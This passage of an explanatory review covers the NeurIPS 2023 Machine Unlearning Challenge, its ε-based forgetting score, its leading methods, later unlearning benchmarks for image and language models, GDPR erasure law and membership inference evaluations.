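# The legacy of the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge in privacy and AI safety

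## The 2023 challenge and what it counted as forgetting

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of some training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge was the first competition on the subject. Researchers at Google and several universities and institutes ran it in autumn 2023 as part of NeurIPS, one of the main annual machine learning conferences, and more than a thousand teams took part. The task was based on a privacy problem in which some of the people whose photographs had been used to train a model wanted them removed. The term "unlearning" is now common in work on language models too, where it covers the deletion of personal data and attempts to remove dangerous knowledge. Much of that work developed independently of the challenge. The challenge is still a good place to start, because its organisers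 had to define what it means for a model to have forgotten something in a way that a computer could score.

### Why deleting the record is not enough

If a company deletes a customer's photograph from its database, a model already trained on the photograph still carries its effect. Training adjusted the model's parameters, the millions of numbers that determine its output, to fit that photograph along with all the others. Its effect is therefore spread across the network and mixed with the effects of thousands of other pictures. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' report on the contest, describes tracing such effects accurately and efficiently as an open problem.

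An outsider may be able to tell that a model was trained on a person's data long after that data was deleted from the database. Models are often more confident in their answers on training examples than on new ones, and a membership inference attack uses that difference to guess whether a given example was in the training data. Pedregosa and Triantafillou (2023), in *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*, warned that such attacks can be highly accurate in some cases.

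The examples to remove make up the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The certain way to remove the forget set's influence is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. This is called the retrained model. But training a large model takes a great deal of computing, and the next deletion request would require doing it all again.

Exact unlearning gives the same distribution of models as retraining would. For deep neural networks, the only known way to achieve this is to retrain at least part of the system. One design splits the training data among several sub-models, so that a deletion request requires retraining only the sub-models that saw the deleted data. This saves nothing if every sub-model saw part of the forget set, and split systems can be less accurate. Approximate unlearning edits the existing model and aims only to come close to a retrained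 one. It is usually much faster, but there is usually no proof that it worked.

Some approximate methods do have mathematical guarantees. In a talk, *Are we making progress in machine unlearning?*, Triantafillou (2024) listed methods with guarantees for convex problems, whose error surface has a single valley, and a few for other problems under tight conditions. Neural networks are not convex. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) later offered a guarantee that does not require knowing how smooth the error surface is, though the network in one of its experiments had only about 4,000 parameters. *SoK* (2026), a survey, lists several more routes to certified unlearning in non-convex models but still treats non-convexity as a key barrier. The challenge dealt with approximate unlearning without such guarantees, so what counted as forgetting depended on how the organisers measured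 it.

### The contest

The organisers trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image classifier, to sort photographs of faces from the CASIA-SURF dataset into ten age groups. It classified 98.98% of its training images and 96.43% of unseen test images correctly. The organisers then supposed that some of the people in the photographs had asked for deletion. Those people's images, about 2% of the training data, formed the forget set. Nobody had images in both the forget set and the rest of the training data.

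Entrants submitted code that took the trained model and the two sets of images and returned a model without the influence of the forget set. Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, hosted the competition from 11 September to 30 November 2023. Triantafillou and colleagues counted 1,338 participants from 72 countries, in 1,121 teams that made 1,923 submissions. The seven prizes ranged from $10,000 down to $5,000, according to *Kaggleで賞金200万円ゲットした話* (toshi_k, 2024), a talk by one of the winners. The organisers rejected any entry that needed more than about 20% of the time retraining took. In practice, the code had to process 512 copies of the model within eight hours, or just under a minute each.

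The organisers wanted better algorithms and a common way of evaluating them. Pedregosa and Triantafillou complained that some papers reported a model's accuracy on the forget set, others its distance from a retrained model, and others the error rate of a membership inference attack, so nobody could compare methods. In their abstract (NeurIPS, 2023), the organisers said this lack of a standard was holding the field back.

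Entrants could not see the face images or the retrained models, and the organisers kept the details of their test secret so that nobody could tailor code to them. A public leaderboard showed each submission's score, and teams worked to raise it. For the final ranking, the organisers drew a fresh split into forget and retain sets. In *Machine Unlearning*, their slides on the event, Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues recall two nightmare scenarios, in which either nobody beat the simple baseline or somebody found a loophole in the scoring and won without unlearning anything. About 40% of leaderboard entries beat the baseline.

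### A definition by comparison with retraining

Training starts from random parameter values and goes through the images in random order, so two models retrained without the forget set will differ from each other. Since there is no single retrained model for an unlearned model to match, the organisers asked whether the population of models that an unlearning algorithm might produce looks like the population that retraining might produce.

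Triantafillou explains the idea as a guessing game. In each round, an auditor inspects a model and guesses whether it was unlearned or retrained. If even a very good auditor does no better than chance over a thousand or so rounds, the unlearning has succeeded.

To put this in symbols, let D be the training data, S the forget set, A the training algorithm and U the unlearning algorithm. The retrained model is A(D∖S) and the unlearned model is U(A(D), S, D). For any set R of possible models, write p(R) for the probability that retraining produces a model in R, and q(R) for the probability that unlearning does. Then U is (ε, δ)-unlearning, for this D, S and A, if every R satisfies both

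p(R) ≤ e^ε · q(R) + δ and

q(R) ≤ e^ε · p(R) + δ.

Unlearning produces any feature the auditor looks for in a model at most e^ε times as often as retraining does, plus a small allowance δ, and the same bound holds with unlearning and retraining swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, the two populations of models are identical, which is exact unlearning. The larger ε is, the more easily the auditor can tell the two populations apart.

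The contest's definition takes its form from differential privacy, a stronger guarantee that no single training example has much effect on the trained model. As *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) notes, a model with differential privacy already meets a deletion guarantee for any single example without an unlearning step, but training this way tends to reduce accuracy. The contest's definition is also weaker than most earlier definitions of unlearning, which required a worst-case guarantee, because it applies to one fixed dataset and one forget set. A small ε for one group of people who request deletion therefore does not guarantee a small ε for the next group.

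### From error rates to a score

Nobody can check every set R of possible models, and a network has too many parameters to compare directly, so the organisers compared outputs. *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (August 2023) describes the procedure. For each image in the forget set, they took 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models and recorded the probability each gave to the correct age group, then rescaled it, which produced 512 values per image for each type of model.

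An "attack" here is a rule for telling the two heaps apart. The simplest rule uses one threshold and assigns everything above it to one heap. Another uses two thresholds and assigns everything between them to the narrower heap, which helps when the unlearned models cluster tightly in the middle of the retrained ones. Each rule has a false positive rate (FPR), the share of retrained models it misclassifies as unlearned, and a false negative rate (FNR), the share of unlearned models it misclassifies as retrained.

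The definition turns these rates into an estimate of ε. Let R be the set of models that the rule labels "unlearned". An unlearned model lands in R with probability 1 − FNR and a retrained one with probability FPR, so the second inequality above becomes 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Solving for ε, and doing the same for the models outside R, gives

ε ≥ max{ log((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR), log((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR) }.

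Each attack gives a lower bound on ε, and the organisers kept the highest one. Sampling error aside, the true ε is at least as high as this estimate. It could be higher, meaning worse forgetting, because a stronger attack might better distinguish the unlearned models from the retrained ones.

If δ = 0 and the strongest attack on a forgotten image has error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the two logarithms are log(0.9/0.2) ≈ 1.50 and log(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.08, and ε is the larger, 2.08. If the strongest attack on another forgotten image has error rates of 0.45 and 0.45, hardly better than guessing, both logarithms are log(0.55/0.45), so ε is about 0.20.

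The organisers then converted each image's ε into points. They divided the scale into bins of width 0.5 and awarded 2/2ⁿ points to an image in bin n. An ε below 0.5 earns 1 point, an ε from 0.5 up to 1 earns half a point, and the reward halves with each further bin, down to the thirteenth. (Bins are numbered from 1 here, as in the 2023 scoring document and the text of the 2024 report, although the report's formula would number the first bin 0.) The first image, with ε = 2.08, falls in the fifth bin and earns 0.0625 points, one sixteenth of the 1 point earned by the second.

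The forgetting score, F, is the average number of points per image in the forget set, so with only these two images F would be 0.53. The final score multiplies F by two ratios, which divide the unlearned models' accuracy by the retrained models' accuracy on the retain set and on test images. If those ratios were 0.98 and 0.95, the final score would be about 0.49.

Actual scores were far lower. Ahn, Lee and colleagues, who came eighth, report in *NeurIPS 2023 Competition* that the baseline scored about 0.046 and their own method about 0.094. Points halve from one bin to the next, so an algorithm roughly doubles its score if it moves every image down one bin, which lowers ε by 0.5. That is a real gain, but at such scores an attacker could still tell unlearned from retrained models on many of the images.

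Averaging also hides the people whose images are forgotten badly. An image with an ε of 6 lowers the algorithm's score by at most that one image's share of the points. The organisers considered scoring by the worst image, but decided that this would be too pessimistic and would fail to separate the algorithms, many of which do about equally badly in the worst case. That is reasonable for ranking entries, but less reassuring for the person with the worst image. When Triantafillou and colleagues later added up each image's ε over twelve methods, some images came close to the maximum on all of them.

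### Erase, then repair

The baseline was to fine-tune the original model on the retain set for one more pass, since networks tend to forget data they are no longer trained on. It was surprisingly hard to beat. toshi_k found that even a second pass lowered the score.

Nearly all the leading entries first damaged the model and then repaired it. The winning team, fanchuan, first pushed the model's predictions on the forget set towards a uniform distribution, as if every age group were equally likely. It then alternated between pushing apart the outputs for forgotten and retained images and training normally on the retain set. The second-placed team, from Kookmin University, used gradients (the directions in which training would move each weight) from both sets to choose 30% of the weights in the network's convolutional layers. It reset those weights and retrained the network, with the other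 convolutional weights learning at a tenth of the speed. Seif Eddine Achour, third, added random noise to the convolutional weights and fine-tuned. Sebastian Oleszko, fourth, reset the 99% of weights with the smallest magnitude and retrained the model on the retain set, with an extra term to keep it about as confident as before. Others reset the first and last layers, or layers picked at random.

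Of the seven leading entries that the organisers later analysed, only the first two used the forget set. The other five damaged the network without regard to whose data they were removing, then repaired it by training on the retain set, which amounts to retraining from a partly trained network instead of from scratch.

Entrants noticed that the scoring also had the side effect of penalising algorithms that did nearly the same thing on every run. To save computing, the organisers started all 512 runs of an entry from the same original model, while the 512 retrained models came from different random starts. A consistent algorithm therefore produced a tight cluster of models, which an attack could distinguish from the wider spread of retrained ones. In experiments by Ahn and colleagues, resetting layers at random scored 0.0617, while choosing what to reset by its estimated importance scored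 0.0486, slightly below plain fine-tuning at 0.0496. They attribute the difference to the importance rule choosing the same parts every time. The fifth-placed pair, toshi_k and a partner, made their 512 models by two different methods and mixed them.

This was legitimate, since the definition of forgetting applies to populations of models, and unpredictability does make an auditor's work harder. But an entry could gain points just by varying its results more, even if no single model retained less of the data it was meant to forget. This matters because a company that answers a deletion request deploys only one model.

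Achour raised a more basic objection in his part of the organisers' slides: the retrained model is not always the ideal, so similarity to it is a poor measure of unlearning. He considered another of his methods successful because it cut accuracy by 24% on the forget set and 1% on the retain set. Under the contest's definition, that result may well be a failure. The retrained model still classified 85.6% of the forgotten images correctly, because it had learned about age from other people's faces. If a model does noticeably worse than that on one person's photographs, an observer can tell that it was altered to forget her. The organisers' position is therefore stronger for privacy, but Achour's is much stronger when the aim is to remove a harmful behaviour and it doesn't matter whether the removal can be detected.

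### The findings of June 2024

After the contest, Triantafillou and colleagues retested seven of the top eight entries (they could not reproduce the fifth) alongside the baseline and five published methods. One published method trained the model to do worse on the forget set while it kept learning from the retain set, and another trained it on random labels for the forgotten images. This time the organisers used 1,024 models on each side and drew fresh ones for every repetition, so the evaluation took far more computation than the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Several contest entries beat the published methods, both on F alone and on the final score. The ranking held under most versions of the test that needed less computation. The exception was the version used in the contest, which had scored fanchuan's method, the least random of the group, too low.

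Oleszko's method had the best forgetting score, but its score also fell the most when the organisers took accuracy into account. A network that has lost 99% of its weights retains little information that could leak, but it has to relearn a lot in a few passes. Other entries also lost accuracy, some on the retain set and some on new images.

The report also compared F with the accuracy gap, the measure most papers on image classifiers had used, which is the difference between the unlearned and the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set. Fine-tuning did badly on both measures, with 93.6% accuracy on the forget set against the retrained model's 85.6%. Otherwise the two measures agreed poorly, and methods with similar gaps had very different values of F. This can happen because two models can each classify 86% of the images correctly and still differ on which images those are and how confident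 they are about each. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found the same with more recent methods. Some came close to retraining on average accuracy but were far from it on individual examples, and the examples with larger gaps leaked more to a membership inference attack.

On a second dataset, only some of the contest entries still beat the published methods. The organisers took FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters sorted by writer, cut it to the size of the face dataset, and ran the methods first with their old settings and then with light tuning. Oleszko's entry was by far the best without tuning. The organisers found no good settings for fanchuan's entry in their small search, and the old random-labels method overtook several of the contest's leaders. The organisers warn that longer tuning might change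 the order again. But in ordinary use nobody would have hundreds of retrained models to tune against, so how a method performs with little tuning may matter more than its best possible score.

Triantafillou and colleagues concluded that the field had made substantial progress by their measure, but acknowledged that the entrants had an advantage that contributed to this result. Entrants had spent weeks improving their code against this score, whereas the inventors of the published methods had often had other measures and uses in mind. To reduce this advantage, the organisers also tuned the published methods on the final score, using a small grid of settings. They did not claim that their definition suits every use of unlearning, and their evidence came from two datasets, one network design and one way of training it.

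## How later benchmarks test whether a model has forgotten

### The contest's methods on a different test

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) tested the contest's methods on measures that the entrants had not tuned them for. It compared 18 approximate methods: seven from the contest's leading teams, eight published ones and three simple baselines.

They used five image datasets, from handwritten digits to faces sorted by age. The networks were the contest's ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. For each of nine dataset-network pairings, a method had to make ten separately trained models forget a random 10% of their training images. Every method got 300 trial settings per pairing, far more tuning than the contest's organisers had given the published methods.

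Cadet and colleagues relied mainly on two measures. The first adds up the differences between the unlearned model's accuracy and the retrained model's on the retain set, the forget set and test images. The second, "indiscernibility", comes from a simple membership inference attack, which uses the model's error on an image to predict whether the image belongs to the forget set or is new to the model. If the attack is right with frequency a, indiscernibility is 1 − |2a − 1|. The score is 1 when the attack is right half the time, and about 0.54 when it is right 73% of the time, as it was against the original model on one dataset.

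For each pairing, they sorted the methods into best, middle and worst groups. The table shows how many times out of nine each contest method reached the best group.

| Method | Place in the contest | Best group, accuracy | Best group, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kookmin University | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Transposed convolutions | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Seif Eddine Achour | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Distillation from the original model | 6 | 7 | 7 |
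| Sebastian Oleszko | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| fanchuan | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Repeated noise | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning (baseline) | – | 8 | 6 |

The contest's winner was one of the less reliable entries in this benchmark. The fifth-placed entry, which the organisers had been unable to reproduce, did very well by simply swapping the rows and columns of the convolutional weights and then training on the retain set. It was also the fastest of the leading methods, averaging 10.6 times the speed of retraining, compared with 5.3 for Kookmin's. Plain fine-tuning did far better than in the contest, where the baseline had made only one pass over the data. In this benchmark, the number of passes was tuned.

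These counts overrate some methods. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, Kookmin's method left the ResNet-18 with 38% accuracy on test images, against 55% for the retrained model. It still got a perfect score for indiscernibility, because the attack compares forgotten images with new ones and the damaged model did equally badly on both. The contest's forgetting score compares unlearned with retrained models, so it would probably have detected this. The simple attack is also unreliable on single images. It labelled 10% of the CIFAR-100 forget set as training images in all ten retrained ResNets, which were not trained on them. Cadet and colleagues therefore tested the best performers with a stronger attack, which analyses each image separately across 640 models. The Kookmin and transposing methods still did well, though on one dataset only.

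Image researchers have since added code from the contest to the methods they compare against. The benchmark *MUBox* (2025) includes four contest entries in its table of methods, three of them under labels that Cadet and colleagues coined.

### Too many models to retrain

The contest's test spread less easily than its methods, mainly because it requires so much computation. The most rigorous version, which uses fresh models for each of 20 repetitions, needs 20,480 retrained models and as many original ones to evaluate a method on one forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues conceded that an evaluation requiring more computation than retraining "defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning". They suggested that a developer could test a method once and then use it for many deletion requests, but only with strong evidence that it behaves predictably on new forget sets and new data. Several entries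 lost their lead on the team's own second dataset, which suggests that methods may not be so predictable.

Some researchers working on image classifiers still compare populations of models but use fewer models. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) compares 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones using KLoM, a measure taken from other researchers' work rather than from the contest. For each image, KLoM measures how much the two groups differ in how strongly their models favour the correct class, with zero for a perfect match. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the same measure with ten models sorted into ten bins, so a single unusual model shifts a tenth of the distribution.

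Retraining a large language model even once is usually impractical. In their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) judge even partial retraining too computationally demanding for models with billions of parameters, and point out that methods that split up the training data don't help once a model is trained. Forgetting is also harder to measure in a language model, because the model can reveal the same fact in countless wordings. In the contest, each face had one correct age group, so each model yielded one number per image.

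Benchmark designers partly avoided the heavy computation of retraining by choosing what the model has to forget. TOFU, a benchmark from 2024, first fine-tunes a language model on about 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. Since the model learned about them only in this short last stage, retraining it means repeating that stage without some of the authors, which takes little compute.

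*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a position paper for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, describes what TOFU and three other benchmarks measure. For each question, TOFU's main test measures the probability a model gives to the correct answer relative to wrong alternatives. It then checks statistically whether the unlearned and retrained models produce the same distribution of values. Because the distribution is over questions, the test needs only one retrained model, but it cannot show how much either model would vary from one training run to the next. The contest used hundreds of models to measure that variation.

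MUSE, another 2024 benchmark, uses a retrained model for only some of its measures. It compares the unlearned and retrained models' vulnerability to a membership inference attack. For memorised text and facts, however, it measures how much the unlearned model's output overlaps with the original text, and treats less overlap as better. RWKU, which tests real-world knowledge, and WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge, have no retrained model. Yoon and colleagues also found papers that use TOFU's questions without its retrained model, so a wrong answer or a refusal counts as forgetting.

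To provide a better reference for unlearning tests, *Hubble* (2025) pretrained language models in pairs: an altered model with certain texts inserted into its training data, and a clean model that never saw them. It then tried three unlearning methods on the largest altered model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion words and word fragments. None of the methods met the target, which was to match the clean model on the material to be forgotten and the altered model on everything else.

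### A contest without a retrained model

SemEval, a yearly series of shared tasks in language processing, held an unlearning contest for language models in 2025. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup close to the one on Kaggle. Twenty-four teams took part. They submitted code, and the organisers ran it on forget and retain sets that the teams had not seen, discarding any run that exceeded a time limit. The paper does not cite the 2023 contest, so the similarity is not evidence of influence.

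The organisers had fine-tuned two language models, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, until they memorised three kinds of document: invented short stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. They kept the test data hidden because a team that had it could have retrained the model on the retain set alone and scored highly. Unlike the Kaggle organisers, they did not retrain any models as a standard for comparison. Ramakrishna and colleagues considered this infeasible for language models because it would mean repeating the pretraining. That is true for the Wikipedia biographies, which were in the original training data, but for the invented documents they could have produced a reference model like TOFU's with little compute.

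The final score was the plain average of three numbers. The first combined twelve measures of whether the model could complete the documents and answer questions about them, rewarding failure on the forget set and success on the retain set. The third was accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam for language models. The second came from a membership inference attack that tried to tell forgotten Wikipedia biographies from similar ones the model had not been shown:

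score = 1 − 2 · |AUC − 0.5|

The AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random forgotten biography as more likely to be training data than a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a score of 1.

With the larger model, the second-placed team, ZJUKLAB, scored 0.944 on the document measures, better than the winner's 0.827. It scored only 0.048 on the attack, which by the formula means an AUC of about 0.976 or 0.024, both equally far from 0.5. In the first case, the attack still recognised nearly every forgotten biography. In the second, the model assigned the forgotten biographies so much lower a probability than unseen ones that an attacker could identify them by reversing the guess. Ramakrishna and colleagues take the low score as a sign that the information was still partly in the model, but the score alone can't distinguish the two cases. The difference matters little to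 the people in the biographies, because an outsider can tell whose were in the data either way.

With the larger model, only three teams did well against the attack, and most scored close to zero. The winner, AILS-NTUA, scored 0.847, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.58 or 0.42. Unlearning lowered its model's MMLU accuracy from 0.494 to 0.443, and the model produced garbage in response to some prompts. Another team had a higher average than the winner, 0.711 against 0.706, but the organisers disqualified it because its model was so badly damaged that its MMLU accuracy had dropped to 0.275, below the minimum they had set.

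### When silence is enough

Yoon and colleagues think much of this work should not be called unlearning. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, with a retrained model as the standard, and use terms such as "suppression", "editing" or "refusal" for the rest.

Yoon and colleagues' best argument is that a model can keep skills it learned from data it was supposed to forget. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's worked solutions to mathematical problems without permission, and later has to make the model unlearn them. A model that refuses every question in that dataset would pass an output test, but it would keep any general improvement in mathematics that it gained from the solutions. A model retrained without the solutions would lack that improvement, so comparing the two models on new problems would reveal the difference.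 Yoon and colleagues want benchmarks to include such problems.

As with the forgotten faces, a lower score is not always better, because a model retrained without the forgotten data may have learned the same fact from the retain set. A model that refuses to answer anything would then seem to have forgotten more than one that never saw the data.

The same observation supports the other side. If the aim is that a chatbot should never give out someone's home address, a retrained model is the wrong standard, because it will repeat the address if a second document contains it. That person needs to know whether anyone can extract the address, and the direct way to find out is to try. Yoon and colleagues accept that non-disclosure is often a sufficient goal. They object to presenting it as removal, and to testing it with one fixed set of prompts when a paraphrase or a little further training may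 bring the answer back. They also call it a reasonable compromise to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term, as long as authors add a qualifier and use evidence that fits it. The qualifier seems to matter more than the word, because it can tell readers, for example, that a paper tested only refusals.

Where retraining is too expensive, they suggest using the best available substitute, such as a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the data, or a smaller model retrained in full. Authors should then state where the substitute can and cannot stand in for a retrained model.

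### Is retraining a sound standard?

All this assumes that "the retrained model" is a definite target. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption fails in the common case where developers train a language model in stages, for instance first to follow instructions and then to refuse dangerous requests. Two models that go through the same stages in a different order can end up with different parameters. Many unlearning methods for language models are "local", Yu and colleagues' term for methods that ignore this training history and use only gradients from the forget set.

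They prove their theorem for linear regression with more parameters than data points. Gradient ascent, the simplest local method, changes the parameters so as to increase the error on the forget set. With squared error, one step turns the parameters θ into (I + M)θ − c. Here M = (2η/k)XᵀX, where X holds the k forgotten inputs and η is the step size, and c also depends only on the forget set and the step size. M and c are therefore the same for both models. Subtract one model's update from the other's and c cancels, so that after t steps the difference between them is

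Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀.

Each step multiplies the difference between the two models by more than 1 in the directions that the forgotten inputs span. If the factor is 1.1, the difference is about 117 times as large after 50 steps. Two models that far apart cannot both be close to a single retrained model.

The theorem is less damaging than its title suggests. Gradient ascent on squared error has no natural stopping point, so a long enough run will move almost any model away from the target, regardless of its training history. The contest's definition also fixes the training procedure, which would include the order of the stages, so an unlearned model would have to match a model retrained in the same order.

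The experiments are more worrying, because the models diverged within a few steps. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets, one of which was a set of safety refusals that came first, second, third or last. They then unlearned the refusals with three local methods. The loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, varied by over 20% with the order. Unlearning was nearly always slowest when the refusals had come last. In a smaller experiment, they trained a model on two wordings of the same unsafe answer and unlearned one of them. In two of six training orders both wordings became unlikely, and in the other four only the targeted one did. A developer who tested the method on one model could therefore misjudge its effect on another.

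The result explicitly excludes methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for unlearning during training, and certified methods. It doesn't apply to any of the contest entries that the organisers analysed, because they all trained on the retain set and the face model had been trained in a single stage. Using the retain set takes a lot of computation for language models, because it may be most of the internet.

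*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026), a paper from Google, raises a second doubt about the standard. It cites the contest report as an example of two-sample testing, which checks whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. The researchers trained a small image classifier, made it forget ten random images, and compared unlearned models with retrained ones. As controls, they also retrained models without the ten images but with a different batch size (the number of images per training step) or half as many steps. A good test should pass these controls, because they were not trained on the forgotten images.

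When the test required identical distributions, three of the four statistics flagged every unlearning method and both controls every time. When it allowed a small difference (ε = 0.1), the results were the reverse of what would be expected, as random labelling always passed and the model retrained with fewer steps always failed. The test had correctly found a difference, but one that had nothing to do with the ten images. The contest had a milder form of this problem, because an entry could lose points for varying too little from run to run.

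Ribero and colleagues therefore propose a three-sample test of whether the unlearned models are closer to the retrained models or to the original ones. A method fails if its unlearned models are closer to the original ones.

| Method | Flagged by two-sample test (ε = 0.1) | Flagged by three-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 10% | 100% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 10% | 100% |
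| Random labels | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained, fewer steps | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained, other batch size | 40% | 0% |

Both controls pass the new test, and random labelling is the only approximate method that does. Ribero and colleagues used simplified versions of the methods and warn against reading the table as a ranking. The test is also less demanding than the contest's, because a model that has moved somewhat more than halfway from the original towards the retrained one can pass while retaining much of the forgotten data's influence.

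Ribero (2026), in a post for Google about this work titled *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, cites the impossibility result as a further reason to give up exact comparison with retraining. Ribero writes that a model can never perfectly forget data through changes to its current settings unless it retraces every step of its training. That claim is much broader than what Yu and colleagues showed, although the next sentence limits it to "standard, local" algorithms. Ribero thanks Eleni Triantafillou, the contest report's lead author, for feedback.

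The post presents the test as a tool for auditors who can only query a system and may have no access to its training data. Such an auditor would still need outputs from retrained models for comparison, and only the developer could do that retraining. The experiments drew 500 samples from each distribution by default, about as many as the contest's 512.

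## Unlearning and the right to have personal data deleted

The contest's scenario reflected the hope that people could withdraw their photographs and a company could remove their influence from its model without the expense of training a new one. Pedregosa and Triantafillou wrote that the aim was to protect the "privacy or rights" of the people in the pictures. A method can serve one of these aims without the other. A company might comply with a deletion request but leave the person as exposed as before, or it might hide her data well without deleting any of it.

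### What European law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data on any of six grounds. For instance, the person may have withdrawn consent where no other legal basis exists, or the organisation may have processed the data unlawfully. The right has five exceptions, including those for freedom of expression and legal claims. Someone who agreed to the use of her photographs and then changed her mind would often have a good case.

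Article 17 does not mention trained models. Machine learning researchers often read it as covering both the photographs and any model trained on them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) describes that reading as still very much up for debate. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, who wrote the paper, think it would probably be extreme to make a company erase a whole model because one person out of thousands asked. The paper has more than thirty authors from machine learning, law and policy, including the contest organisers Triantafillou and Kairouz.

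The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators agree common positions, addressed part of the question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish regulator had requested. The board concluded that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reproduce it. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract such data, or obtain it through queries, by any means reasonably likely to be used. Regulators have to decide this case by case, and the board names membership inference as one realistic way to get information out of a model. Parameters can therefore contain personal data in the legal sense, which any argument that Article 17 applies to them must first establish. How thoroughly a company would then have to change them remains open.

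The opinion gives unlearning a modest place among the optional safeguards that can help a company show that its interest in using the data outweighs people's objections. For example, the company could let people report that a model repeats their data, then try to fix the problem with unlearning techniques. For models already in use, the board also mentions output filters and later training that attempts to "remove or suppress" personal data, without choosing between the two.

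If a company trained its model unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase the offending part of the dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself. Lawyers call the deletion of a model "algorithmic disgorgement". Deletion removes what the model learned from one person's data, but also what it learned from everyone else's. The EDPB expects such orders to be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether retraining would fix the problem and what is technically and financially feasible.

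Shrishak (2025) judged that retraining without the person's data implements the right to deletion effectively, while approximate unlearning lacks strong guarantees. The EDPB commissioned this report, *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, but it does not necessarily reflect the EDPB's position. Shrishak also considered membership inference an unreliable test of deletion, because a well-built model resists such attacks even before unlearning. According to the Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era*, some regulators have proposed filtering outputs instead, an approach that AI companies seem to have adopted.

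Most enforcement still deals with more ordinary failures. In 2025, 32 European authorities looked into how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists seven recurring problems, none of which is about trained models. They include untrained staff, data left in back-ups, and weak anonymisation in place of deletion.

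### Attacks fitted to one person

If a regulator accepted approximate unlearning, it would need evidence that the method protects the person who asked for deletion. Hayes, Shumailov, Triantafillou and colleagues (2024) found in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* that the usual evidence overstated this protection.

Most papers had used what Hayes and colleagues call a population attack, which applies one rule to every example. The rule might be that any image the model classifies with more than 90% confidence was in the training data. But some images are much harder to classify than others. Suppose models not trained on a certain blurred photograph give the correct label a probability of about 20%, and an unlearned model gives it 60%. A probability of 60% is unremarkable for images in general, but for this one it is a strong sign that the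 model was once trained on it. A per-example attack therefore builds a separate rule for each image.

To build these rules, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. From each classifier they made 40 unlearned versions, each forgetting a different selection of 200 images from one class, for a total of 10,240 unlearned models. For each image, they had 128 models that had learned and unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it. They fitted a bell curve to each group's outputs and checked which curve better explained a new model's output.

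Before unlearning, the population attack and the per-example attack were both right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the population attack fell below 55%, close to guessing. The per-example attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so it would be right 60 to 65% of the time if the population attack were right 55% of the time. That is far from certain identification, but these figures are averages, and some images became easier to identify after unlearning than before. The two attacks ranked the methods similarly, so the population attack, which needs less computation, may still be good enough for choosing between methods. The contest's forgetting score also examined each image separately, so the criticism that population attacks understate the remaining risk applies mainly to simpler tests.

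The results for a language model were worse. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google model, on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 of their own: 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts such as a salary, and 100 false statements. They then tried to unlearn each of these three groups with two simple methods. Except on the random strings, the per-example attack was always at least 80% accurate.

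The random strings showed why it is hard to do better. One method hid them best after two passes, but by the tenth the attack worked as well as it had before unlearning. By then the model predicted the strings so badly that its large errors revealed them. Hayes and colleagues tried dropping each string from the unlearning process once the model gave it about the same probability as a model that had never been trained on it. But unlearning the remaining strings kept lowering the probability of many that had been dropped, and the attack was still right more than 75% of the time.

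These attackers know how the developer trained the model, can draw on similar data and can train many models of their own. Hayes and colleagues admit that these advantages may be unrealistic in most settings, but argue that privacy has to hold in the worst case. Their image classifiers were also probably easier to attack than a well-trained commercial model, because they were trained without data augmentation (random changes to the pictures) and reached only 73% accuracy on new images.

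### The people who asked for nothing

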